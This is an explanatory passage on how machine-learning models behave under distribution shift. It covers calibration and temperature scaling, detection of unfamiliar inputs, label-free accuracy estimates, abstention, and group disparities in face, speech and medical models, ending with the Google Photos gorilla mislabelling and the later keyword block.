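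One of those methods was temperature scaling, which divides every score by a constant T before applying softmax. With T = 2, the 67% in the example above becomes 51%. Developers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data, and T stays fixed when the data change. Another method was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks. The networks' predictions may match on familiar images but differ on new ones, and averaging then lowers the confidence.

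On the small photographs, the median ECE across all the distorted test sets was 0.127 for a standard network, 0.049 after temperature scaling and 0.037 for an ensemble. On the worst quarter of these sets, ECE was at least 0.288, 0.180 and 0.110, respectively. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made the probabilities slightly less accurate. Most methods still gave high confidence when models trained on handwritten digits received pictures of letters.

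### Measurements on newer models

Some newer image models start out underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three of them with three older designs. On ordinary test photographs, ConvNeXt, a newer model, was 86.2% accurate with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older vision transformer was 81.8% accurate with an ECE of 0.038. On a new set of photographs collected in the same way, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

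The shift raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, but in the newer models this partly offset their initial underconfidence. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence, so it can no longer offset the effect of the shift. Scaling cut ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary photographs to 0.016, but on the most heavily distorted images it raised the ECE of EVA, another new model, by 0.034.

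Results were much worse on satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers called features. They attached a simple classifier to each encoder and added artificial cloud to the test images. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear images to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under the heaviest. The average ECE was below 0.04 on clear images, but under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, depending on the encoder. Low accuracy is understandable because heavy cloud can hide what a classifier needs, but a well-calibrated model would also have had low confidence.

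These classifiers were well calibrated at the start, so they had little underconfidence to offset the overconfidence that shift causes. This may be why they did worse than the newer models in the study by Hekler and colleagues. Lehmann and colleagues suggest another cause. In encoders pretrained on satellite images, the features changed less when the image was damaged, so the classifier's confidence also changed little. The evidence is correlational, and one encoder whose features changed just as little was the least overconfident of all.

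Temperature scaling fitted on clear images did not help. Under moderate cloud, the average ECE of the encoders pretrained on satellite images was 0.400 without it and 0.403 with it. A more elaborate classifier that estimates its own uncertainty roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found a similar trade-off in eight tasks with natural shifts, several of them medical. Adding a few unrelated photographs of textures to the data used to choose T improved calibration after a shift, but often made it worse on familiar data. Ensembles of models pretrained on large general datasets gave the best results overall.

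Language models can state their confidence in words or numbers, but how well it matches their accuracy varies with the model and the questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, and two models gave more accurate probabilities than the human tester. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 88% and that, in a test with four levels of difficulty, models were more overconfident on harder questions. On culturally unfamiliar questions in *MSQA* (2026), most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they stated more than 90% confidence. The paper calls GPT-5.2's calibration reasonable, but the model's expected calibration error (ECE) of 34 percentage points is larger than the ECE in the invented table.

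The gap between confidence and accuracy can be even wider on research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled about 10% of the conjectures. Selecting problems this way exaggerates the gap, because it favours those whose difficulty the model has underestimated. Training can make stated confidence more accurate, and *CALIBER* (2026) found that gains from training on mathematics partly carried over to general science and trivia questions.

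### Flagging single inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. It needs no labels from deployment and can flag an input before anyone acts on the prediction. The simplest detectors flag inputs with low softmax confidence, while others flag inputs whose features lie far from those of the training examples.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that neither a model's confidence nor an input's distance from other examples measures whether the input comes from a new distribution. A blurred photograph of a familiar animal can give low confidence, and an unusual but valid example can lie far from the others. They found that larger models and more data do not remove this mismatch. A detector can also miss familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. Hodge and colleagues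 describe a traffic-sign reader for European cars that may fail on a Chinese sign, or on a sign that was in its training data but that it failed to learn. A detector that looks for unfamiliar signs could catch the Chinese sign and miss the other.

Shortcuts also cause a problem when an input contains the shortcut but not the object. Zohrabi and colleagues tested 11 existing detectors and their own method, SPROD, on such images. The table gives the AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector ranks a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random image of a known class.

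| Known classes | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | Distance to nearest training images | SPROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds and land birds | Landscapes without birds | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Blond and other hair | Bald men | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| City and country cars | Scenes without cars | 0.39 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 100 kinds of object | Shortcuts without the object | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

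With a score of 0.39, the confidence-based detector usually ranked an empty scene as more familiar than a car. An empty street can produce high confidence for "city car", while a city car photographed in the countryside produces low confidence because the object and the background suggest different labels. Distance-based detectors avoid some of these errors, but their features may also reflect the background shortcut.

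SPROD represents each class by several average feature vectors. It first computes one average per class, then sorts the training images by whether the nearest average is that of their own class. Images in a class that resemble another class, perhaps because they share its background, then get their own average. This improved detection, but with a threshold that accepted 95% of the images from the known classes, SPROD also accepted 94% of the bald men.

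### Testing a batch of new data

Some shifts are visible only across many inputs. One cow on sand is unremarkable, but a batch in which half the cows stand on sand differs from the training set. A statistical test can compare a batch of new inputs with a batch of familiar ones and estimate how often chance would produce such a difference. The test needs enough new data, and it cannot detect concept shift if the inputs stay the same. It may also flag a harmless change, such as a camera that places every animal slightly further to the left.

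Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, designed a test, the Detectron, that responds only to changes that may make the model's answers unreliable. It checks whether other classifiers could fit the training data equally well and still give different answers on the new inputs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Take the classifier f that is already in use, its labelled training data and a small batch of N new inputs without labels.
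2. Train another classifier g of the same kind to give the correct labels on the training data and to disagree with f on the new inputs.
3. Remove the new inputs on which g disagrees with f, then train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Repeat until there are five such classifiers or no inputs are left.
4. Record the share of the batch on which at least one of them disagreed with f.
5. Do the same with 100 random batches of familiar data that f was not trained on. Raise an alarm if the new batch has a higher share than 95 of them.

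In step 2, training minimises

Σ ℓ(g(x), y) over the training data + λ Σ ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)) over the new inputs

where ℓ is the usual loss and ℓ̃ is low when g spreads its probability over the classes that f did not choose. Ginsberg and colleagues set λ = 1/(N + 1). If each correct training label counts as one point and each disagreement as λ points, disagreeing on all N new inputs earns less than one point. The classifier should therefore never give up a correct training label to gain disagreements.

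In the underspecified task where every training cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, f and g disagree about a cow on sand if f uses shape and g uses the ground. A batch of such cows would produce many disagreements and trigger an alarm. If the new photographs only place the animals slightly further left, a classifier that ignores position cannot easily disagree with f on them without also making errors on familiar images.

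The table shows how often one version of the test detected three real shifts, compared with the best of seven earlier methods for each batch size. This version measures how evenly the classifiers' averaged probabilities are spread, and it usually detected more shifts than the version that counts disagreements. Every method had a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| New data | Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
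|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, collected again | Detectron | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| | Best earlier method | 33% | 52% | 74% |
| Tumour patches, new hospital | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | Best earlier method | 42% | 62% | 89% |
| Heart patients, other health systems | Detectron | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| | Best earlier method | 15% | 51% | 98% |

The advantage on small batches is large for the medical data, but for the photographs it is within the margin of error at the first two batch sizes. The researchers also found that f was more accurate on the inputs where all the classifiers agreed, which suggests that the classifiers tended to disagree on inputs that f got wrong. But all three shifts in the table lowered accuracy, and the 5% false-alarm rate comes from data with no shift, so these results do not show how often the test would ignore a harmless shift.

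The Detectron also requires hundreds of short training runs, though most can be done before deployment. After an alarm, a hospital still has to decide what to do. Ginsberg and colleagues warn that if the hospital does not use the model, its patients may receive worse care than patients elsewhere, so developers should still collect more varied data.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Another group of methods estimates how accurate a model is on new data. A simple one assumes that accuracy falls by as much as average confidence. In the invented table, average confidence falls by 6 percentage points, so this method would estimate that accuracy falls from 87% to 81%, when it actually falls to 53%. Another sets a confidence threshold that 87% of held-out predictions exceed, matching the model's 87% accuracy on that data. If 60% of the new predictions exceed the threshold, the estimated accuracy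 is 60%. A third estimates accuracy from how often different models agree.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it compared each method's ranking of the models with their true ranking by accuracy, using a rank correlation where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse. This measures whether a method can pick the better model, which is easier than estimating its accuracy.

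| Test data | Average confidence | Confidence threshold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, artificial damage | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Large photographs, collected again | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Wildlife, new cameras | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tumour patches, new hospital | −0.51 | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Water birds on land | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| Blond men | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | −0.75 | 0.05 | −0.53 |

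The last three rows are groups for which a shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the photographs of faces, for example, most blond people in the training data are women, and the models often label blond men "not blond" with high confidence. A method that relies on confidence would count many of these errors as correct predictions. Measuring agreement between models can fail too, because models that use the same shortcut make the same mistakes.

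Yu and colleagues checked whether small groups are difficult in themselves. They split another dataset by class, so that no strong shortcut defined the groups, and the average correlation was then between 0.64 and 0.79. They conclude that shortcuts play a key role in the failures. The comparison supports this, although it involves different images and only five of the ten methods, and each shortcut group had only 30 models to rank. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the original model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model, which may not share the same shortcuts. It still uses the original model to set the scale of confidence, and that model tends to become overconfident after a shift.

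### Abstention

A model can also abstain, which means withholding a prediction or passing the case to a person. It usually abstains when its confidence is below a threshold, and developers can use the same rule to withhold labels that might offend someone. The rule never passes confident errors to a person, because their confidence is above the threshold.

Suppose the invented model sends every case with less than 90% confidence to human reviewers. Before the shift, they review 300 of the 1,000 cases, and 35 errors go unreviewed. After the shift, they review 500 cases, but 175 errors go unreviewed, five times as many as before.

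Lehmann and colleagues tested abstention on their satellite images by withholding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence. This improved accuracy on clear images, but the gain shrank towards zero as the damage to the images increased. The smaller gain is weak evidence that confidence became less informative, because when only 15% of predictions are right, even a perfect choice of which tenth to withhold raises accuracy only to about 17%. A better measure is how far a ranking by confidence falls short of a perfect ranking, averaged over every possible rate of abstention. This shortfall, which is 0 for a perfect ranking, rose from 0.038 on clear images to 0.187 under moderate cloud, so confidence had become a much poorer guide to which predictions were wrong.

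*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six language models could tell which text a teenager had written. For five models, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher on wrong answers. Having a person review only the low-confidence answers would then select the wrong cases, though the study covers a single narrow task.

Lehmann and colleagues suggest basing abstention on changes in a model's features instead of its confidence, but have not shown that this works. A more direct safeguard is to have people check a random sample of the confident predictions as well. In the invented example, 100 checks after the shift would put accuracy at about 65%, give or take roughly 9 percentage points. If the checkers can establish the right answers, this is precise enough to show that the stated 95% is wrong, whatever caused the errors.

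## Why the errors fall on some groups more than others

Checking a random sample of predictions can show that a model has become less accurate overall, but a sample of 100 would include only about five people from a group that makes up 5% of users. Suppose the model is right 97% of the time for most users and 60% of the time for that group. Its average accuracy is

0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60% = 95.2%

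As with the rare night images, the failure is hard to see in the average, because fixing it completely would raise the average by less than two points. If the two groups later become equal in size, the average falls to 78.5%, even though the model has not changed.

Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for the group on which the model does worst, is 60% here both before and after the change. In a subpopulation shift, average accuracy becomes Σ βₖ accuracyₖ, where βₖ is group k's new share of users, so it can't fall below worst-group accuracy whatever the shares are. This is no longer guaranteed if the people within a group also change, for instance if a hospital's older patients now come from another country.

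Worst-group accuracy also depends on which groups the evaluators thought to list. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, used standard training to fit a network to intensive-care records and measured 80.0% accuracy on average and 72.1% for the worst group. They warn that the groups that matter may become clear only after deployment, as when new variants and vaccination changed which COVID-19 patients doctors needed to distinguish. But listing more groups can make the worst score misleading, because results for small groups are noisy. If a model's true accuracy is 90% for each of 20 groups, and the test set has 50 people from each, the lowest of the 20 scores will typically be about 82% by chance.

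Real gaps in error rates between groups have two main causes. The training data may contain too few examples of a group, or the model may use group membership as a shortcut.

### Too few examples

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The researchers had to build a balanced test set because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing benchmark and 86.2% of another. The companies' training data were not public, so the researchers could not prove that missing examples caused the gap. But a company that tested its system on benchmarks like these could easily have overlooked the gap.

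Speech recognition offers better evidence about causes. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They matched the recordings by the speaker's age and gender and by length, and calculated

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the system replaced with others, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number actually spoken. The average was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and every system had a large gap. Averages understate the practical difference. If a transcript with more than half its words wrong is useless, then 23% of the Black speakers' recordings produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers'.

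The researchers' tests suggest that the gap comes from the acoustic models, which turn sound into candidate words, and from training recordings with too little African American speech. When the researchers compared short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, the gap was just as large. Vocabulary was not the problem, since the systems could produce at least 98% of the words spoken by either group. Grammar did not seem to be the problem either. The researchers used publicly available language models as stand-ins for the companies' own, and these predicted the Black speakers' word sequences slightly better overall, although they did worse on constructions such as "he a pastor".

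Some of the gap could be regional, because all the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers lived elsewhere. But the Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used the fewest features of African American English, and their median error rate of 0.20 was close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento. The systems seem to have failed on the dialect, which many but not all of the Black speakers shared.

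### What later audits found

Larger models and more data have not consistently narrowed such gaps. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 speech systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, it compared a standard American or British accent with the minority accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two sets. In one of those, it widened again with the latest systems.

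With only 16 systems, a moderate improvement could easily fail to reach statistical significance, so there may also have been improvement in the other six. The evidence of setbacks is clearer. On one set of recordings, the error rate for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with a 2023 system from Meta than with an earlier system from another company. Meta designed its system to cover more than a thousand languages, but its developers had not tested it on any benchmark meant to represent different English accents. In the developers' reports for all the systems, only 12 of 61 evaluations took accents into account.

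*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) used recordings in which Americans of different ethnicities all read the same prompts. Black speakers had the highest error rate in all nine models tested. The most accurate model got 8.5% of their words wrong and 2.8% of white speakers' words. The gap of 5.7 points is far smaller than the 16 points in the study by Koenecke and colleagues, but the ratio is larger, at 3.0 instead of 1.8. Because a gap can look smaller or larger depending on whether one subtracts or divides, Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the difference and the ratio. Read prompts are easier to transcribe than interviews, so these figures do not establish a trend.

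Whisper-large-v3 had similar error rates for Black speakers (10.3%) and white speakers (9.4%), which the researchers take as a real narrowing of the gap. But its errors were still very uneven across ethnic groups. The researchers also report that the highest rate for any group was 3.13 times the lowest, so some other group must have had a rate of about 3.3%. White speakers had joined the groups with high error rates. On Indian-accented speech, the model did worse than a version about a sixth of its size, mainly because it added words that nobody had said.

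These errors can affect medical care. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, tested four speech recognition systems on conversations between nurses and home-care patients in New York, where transcripts could help identify patients at risk. All four were less accurate for Black patients. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*, a review, reports that one Amazon system had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. The transcripts came from only ten patients, though, so a few unusual voices could account for much of the difference.

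In police work, an error can turn an innocent person into a suspect. In December 2025, Britain's National Physical Laboratory reported on software that police use to compare a suspect's image with custody photographs. With a low threshold for declaring a match, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, according to a news report archived in the AI Incident Database. The Home Office said it had since bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the old software dated from 2020 and that its maker had updated it several times since. Documents described in Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* show that the bias had been known for more than a year.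 Police forces had argued against a measure that addressed it, complaining that they got fewer potential suspects, and more training examples would not have solved that part of the problem.

### Group membership as a shortcut

A model can also treat groups unequally when it has plenty of training examples of each. Suppose a faint shadow appears on the X-rays of 60% of people with some disease and 20% of people without it. At the hospital that supplied the training data, half the older patients have the disease but only a tenth of the younger ones do. Among patients with the shadow, 75% of the older ones and 25% of the younger ones are therefore ill. A model that can recognise age from the image will learn to predict these two risks. A hospital that acts on any risk above 50% will then catch 60% of the ill older patients and none of the ill younger ones.

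Those predictions are correct on average at that hospital. If the model moves to a hospital where half the younger patients are ill too, a younger patient with the shadow has a 75% chance of being ill. The model still predicts 25%, and it misses every ill younger patient. The survey *Supervised Algorithmic Fairness in Distribution Shifts* (2024) uses the term dependence shift for this kind of change in the link between a group and the correct answer.

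In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on 357,167 chest X-rays from Boston to find out whether medical models use such shortcuts. The networks learned to recognise an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or a scan with no abnormality. The researchers tested them on five other collections, from California, Maryland (two), Spain and Vietnam, and repeated parts of the study with images of eyes and skin.

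The researchers measured fairness as the difference between two groups in the rate of the more dangerous error, which is missing a disease or declaring an ill person healthy. Ordinary training produced gaps of up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Gaps also appeared between men and women and between Black and white patients.

The researchers then measured how much demographic information each network had encoded. They froze the network and trained a simple classifier to predict age, race or sex from the features the network computes just before its final answer. The better this classifier did, the more demographic information the features contained. Networks that encoded more of it also tended to have larger fairness gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases Yang and colleagues highlight. They acknowledge that encoded information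 need not affect the diagnosis.

Several training methods reduced the gaps at the original site, some by giving more weight to particular groups and others by penalising features that revealed the group. For an enlarged heart, ordinary training left a 20-point difference in the rate of missed cases between the youngest and oldest adults, and the best methods closed this gap while keeping AUROC about the same. But among networks that identified scans with no abnormality, those with more equal error rates had less equal calibration, so a predicted risk of 30% was further from the true rate for one group than for the other.

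### Fairness that did not carry over

When Yang and colleagues tested the Boston networks on the other collections, those with a higher AUROC in Boston also had a higher one elsewhere, much as Miller and colleagues found for accuracy. Fairness did not follow this pattern. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute that Yang's team examined, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps at the new sites, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak.

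A network trained in California and tested in Boston shows how this can happen. In California it declared ill women and ill men healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston the rate for women was 3.2 points higher. The new gap follows from a simple identity:

new gap = old gap + change in women's error rate − change in men's error rate

The error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which accounts for the new gap apart from rounding. A method that equalises error rates in California fixes only the first term and does not limit the other two, which depend on how the move affects each group.

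Yang and colleagues also asked how a developer with data from only one site should choose a network for use elsewhere. Choosing the network whose features revealed least about a patient's group led to smaller gaps at the new sites than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original site. This makes sense if the link between group and disease varies from place to place. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ overstates the strength of the evidence. A rank test on the study's 42 combinations of site, diagnosis and attribute could not produce a value that small, so the researchers presumably calculated it from the 1,000 random resamples they drew from those combinations. Race was also available for only one of the five outside collections, so the evidence is mostly about age and sex.

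### When several things change at once

Developers might be able to correct for the differences between two hospitals if they knew exactly what those differences were. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) designed statistical tests to identify such differences in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, and applied them to a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs. They trained the model on 12,024 cases from two American states, where its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the difference was 12.86 points.

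Write a for a patient's age and sex, y for the skin condition and x for the photographs. The researchers assumed that age and sex influence the condition, and that all three affect the photographs. They then tested whether three equalities held between the American data (p₀) and the Colombian data (p∗):

| Equality | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| p₀(a) = p∗(a) | The same mix of patients | Rejected: the Colombian patients were older |
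| p₀(y∣a) = p∗(y∣a) | The same conditions among similar patients | Rejected for 3 of 27 categories |
| p₀(x∣y, a) = p∗(x∣y, a) | Similar photographs of similar patients with the same condition | Rejected |

The second and third equalities are tests of conditional independence, which check whether a variable still depends on the site after accounting for its causes. To test the second, the researchers reweighted the cases until both sites had the same mix of ages and sexes, then compared how often each condition occurred.

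If the third equality held, the differences between groups in missed cases and false alarms would be the same at both sites, even if the first two failed. Rejecting it also rules out a simple correction for label shift, which assumes that people with the same condition look the same everywhere. Each standard correction handles one of these changes and assumes the others are absent, but here all three had occurred.

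In a second experiment, the researchers used intensive-care records from a Boston hospital to build a model that predicted which patients would stay longer than three days. They trained it on 17,641 patients in general units and tested it on 10,442 patients in cardiac units. Before any adjustment, its accuracy varied by about 7 points between age groups in both types of unit. Adjusting its predictions to equalize error rates across ages in the general units reduced the difference in accuracy there to 0.8 points, but increased it to 11.4 points in the cardiac units.

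In the original results, patients aged 45 to 64 were among those for whom the model performed badly in the general units, but it performed comparatively well for them in the cardiac units. This suggests that an adjustment in their favour would have helped the wrong people after the move. Schrouff and colleagues think the difference stemmed from the reason for each patient's admission, which the model did not receive and which affects almost everything else in the record.

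These tests need labelled data from the new site and a correct account of what causes what. Failing to reject an equality does not prove that it holds, especially in small samples, so the tests are better at showing that a planned correction will fail than that it will work.

### Whether a model should ignore demographic attributes

Yang and colleagues treat demographic features as shortcuts but acknowledge that some carry medical information. Sex, for example, directly affects breast cancer risk, and a model that ignored it would be worse for everyone. In the example of the X-ray with the faint shadow, suppose the original hospital has equal numbers of older and younger patients and still acts on any risk above 50%.

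| | Model uses age | Model ignores age |
|---|---|---|
| Stated risk, older patient with the shadow (true risk 75%) | 75% | 56% |
| Stated risk, younger patient with the shadow (true risk 25%) | 25% | 56% |
| Ill older patients missed | 40% | 40% |
| Ill younger patients missed | 100% | 40% |
| Flagged younger patients who are healthy | None flagged | 75% |

The first two rows support using age. Doctors and patients need to know the actual risk, and a model that ignores age overstates it for the young and understates it for the old. Three of every four younger patients it flags would have follow-up tests they did not need. Equal error rates can also be worthless, since a hospital could achieve them here by missing every ill older patient as well as every ill younger one. If missing every ill younger patient is unacceptable, the hospital can use the accurate risks and set a lower threshold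 for treatment. In general, when a disease is more common in one group, someone has to choose between equal error rates and accurate risks for every group, because a model cannot have both.

People who want models to ignore such attributes can reply that the 75% and 25% are accurate only where the data came from. At the second hospital, half the younger patients were ill. The model that used age missed all of these cases, while the one that ignored age would have caught 60%. The training labels may also be wrong. If doctors have often overlooked a disease in Black patients, it will look rarer among them than it is, and a model that uses race will keep missing it. Race may also affect the diseases in this study only indirectly, for example through income, and Yang and colleagues note that such links can vary between places and over time.

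Much of the disagreement is about whether the link between group and disease will hold where people use the model. Sex is a core feature for breast cancer because that link will hold. There is little reason to expect the same of race and a collapsed lung, and networks that encoded less demographic information were fairer at new sites, which supports leaving race out. Age is harder to classify because it has real effects on the body but also determines who gets referred to which hospital. Yang and colleagues suggest matching a model's reliance on each attribute to that attribute's true causal effect, which is sensible but requires knowing the effect. They leave the choice to whoever deploys the model.

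A hospital still needs to record its patients' age, sex and race even when these attributes have been removed from its model. Without them, it cannot calculate error rates for each group or find out that a model which was fair in Boston misses more women in its own wards.

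## When a wrong prediction is offensive

In 2015 Google's photo-sorting app, Google Photos, labelled some pictures of dogs as horses and some pictures of two Black people as gorillas, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. An accuracy score counts each of these as one wrong label, so an app that labels two pictures of dogs as horses scores worse than one that labels a single picture of a Black person as a gorilla. Mistaking a dog for a horse might make someone laugh, but the gorilla label repeated a comparison that racists have used for centuries to deny that Black people are fully human.

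### How sure a model has to be

Suppose a model gives a label a probability p of being right. Showing a right label brings a benefit b, such as making a photo easier to find, and showing a wrong one does harm c. Both are measured against showing no label, which counts as zero. The expected value of showing the label is

pb − (1 − p)c

This is positive when p(b + c) is greater than c, so the app should show the label only if

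p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong label does as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is one half. If a wrong label does 1,000 times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold is 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the general form of this rule and points out that it can be best to act as if the less probable answer were true. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. Standard learning algorithms aim for accuracy, which treats both errors as equally bad and so amounts to a threshold of 0.5 when there are two classes.

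With more than two classes, the harm of a wrong label also depends on what the picture shows. Calling a chimpanzee a gorilla harms nobody. Suppose a model gives a picture a 98% probability of showing a gorilla, 1.95% a chimpanzee and 0.05% a person. If a correct label is worth 1, mislabeling a chimpanzee −1 and mislabeling a person −1,000, the expected value of the label "gorilla" is 0.98 − 0.0195 − 0.5 = 0.46. Showing the label is therefore worthwhile, even though 98% is well below the 99.9% required with only gorillas and people. The 0.05% chance of a person lowers the expected value by 0.5, so the decision depends heavily on a probability that is very hard to estimate.

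The harm from an error is also hard to estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for testing language models: a model should answer only if it is more than t confident, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 999 points for t = 0.999. The paper describes matching penalties to real harm as impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. It recommends openly stating a somewhat arbitrary threshold instead. This is reasonable for an exam, but a company that labels family photographs still has to decide how bad each error would be.

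### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule assumes that the model is calibrated. With b = 1 and c = 1,000, a label with a predicted probability of 99.95% is worth 0.9995 − 0.5, or about half a unit. If a shift lowers the true probability to 99% but the predicted probability stays the same, each label is worth 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. A drop in accuracy of less than one percentage point turns a small gain into a large loss, and the app keeps showing the labels because the predicted probability has not changed.

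A change in how common each answer is can do far more damage than that. Suppose developers train a network on equal numbers of gorillas and people, and it correctly learns to give a certain kind of picture odds of 999 to 1 in favour of "gorilla". In users' albums, people might be 1,000 times as common as gorillas. If the pictures in each class look the same as in training, the correct odds become 999 to 1,000, a probability of about 50%. Elkan gives a formula for this label-shift correction, but it would not help if a larger share of the people in users' albums had dark skin than in the training data.

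*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that a model needs to be calibrated only at the threshold where it makes its decisions. This is hard to verify when the threshold is 0.999. Reviewers would have to check about 3,000 labels and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in a thousand. To be as confident about a group that appears in 5% of the pictures, they would need a random sample of about 60,000 pictures.

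Good calibration overall can also hide a group for which the model is overconfident. Suppose software labels 10,000 pictures of hands holding something as "gun", each with 99.95% confidence, and five of the labels are wrong. The model is perfectly calibrated. But if all five errors are among the 500 pictures of dark-skinned hands, the accuracy for those pictures is 99%:

| Pictures | Right labels | Wrong labels | Total value (b = 1, c = 1,000) |
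|---|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned hands | 9,500 | 0 | +9,500 |
| Dark-skinned hands | 495 | 5 | −4,505 |
| All | 9,995 | 5 | +4,995 |

The rule approves these labels because the total is positive, although one group bears all the harm. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) shows that one can repair ordinary miscalibration by either moving the threshold or correcting the probabilities. The two repairs take equal effort because both require an estimate of how often the model is right at each level of confidence. Neither works here because pictures from both groups have the same score, so any threshold will accept or reject them together.

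### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google released the Photos app in May 2015. At the end of June, Jacky Alciné, a Brooklyn programmer of Haitian descent, posted a screenshot showing the app had filed selfies of him and a Black friend under "Gorillas". CBS News' *Google apologizes for mis-tagging photos of African Americans* notes that the other albums in the screenshot, including airplanes, skyscrapers, bikes and a graduation, looked correct. About two hours later Yonatan Zunger, a senior engineer at Google, asked permission to examine Alciné's account. Google apologised, stopped using the label and promised longer-term work on words that need care in photos of people and on better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

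Eight years later, The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) reported an explanation from two former employees who had worked on the technology. They said that Google had put too few photos of Black people in the training collection, and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release for the company to discover the problem. If they are right, the problem was a subpopulation shift, because people who were rare in the training data were ordinary users of the app.

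The account is plausible, and it comes from people who had worked on the system. But it explains more easily why the network was bad at recognising Black people than why it labelled them "gorilla". Perhaps dark skin or fur was common in the training pictures of gorillas and rare in those of people, so the network learned to use darkness to tell them apart. Outsiders could not test this without the training data and the model. Google also did not publish the model's confidence in the label, so nobody outside the company knows whether a higher confidence threshold would have prevented the error.

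In 2018 the magazine WIRED tested Google Photos on 40,000 images, including many of animals. *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reports that the app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". Google confirmed that it had blocked these words. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked.

The block had widened by 2023, when The New York Times searched 44 images of people, animals and objects. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but none of the gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys. Apple's photo app gave similar results, and a search for "gorilla" returned only pictures containing the word, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape. Both apps could find lemurs. A Google spokesman said the company had decided that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of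 harm".

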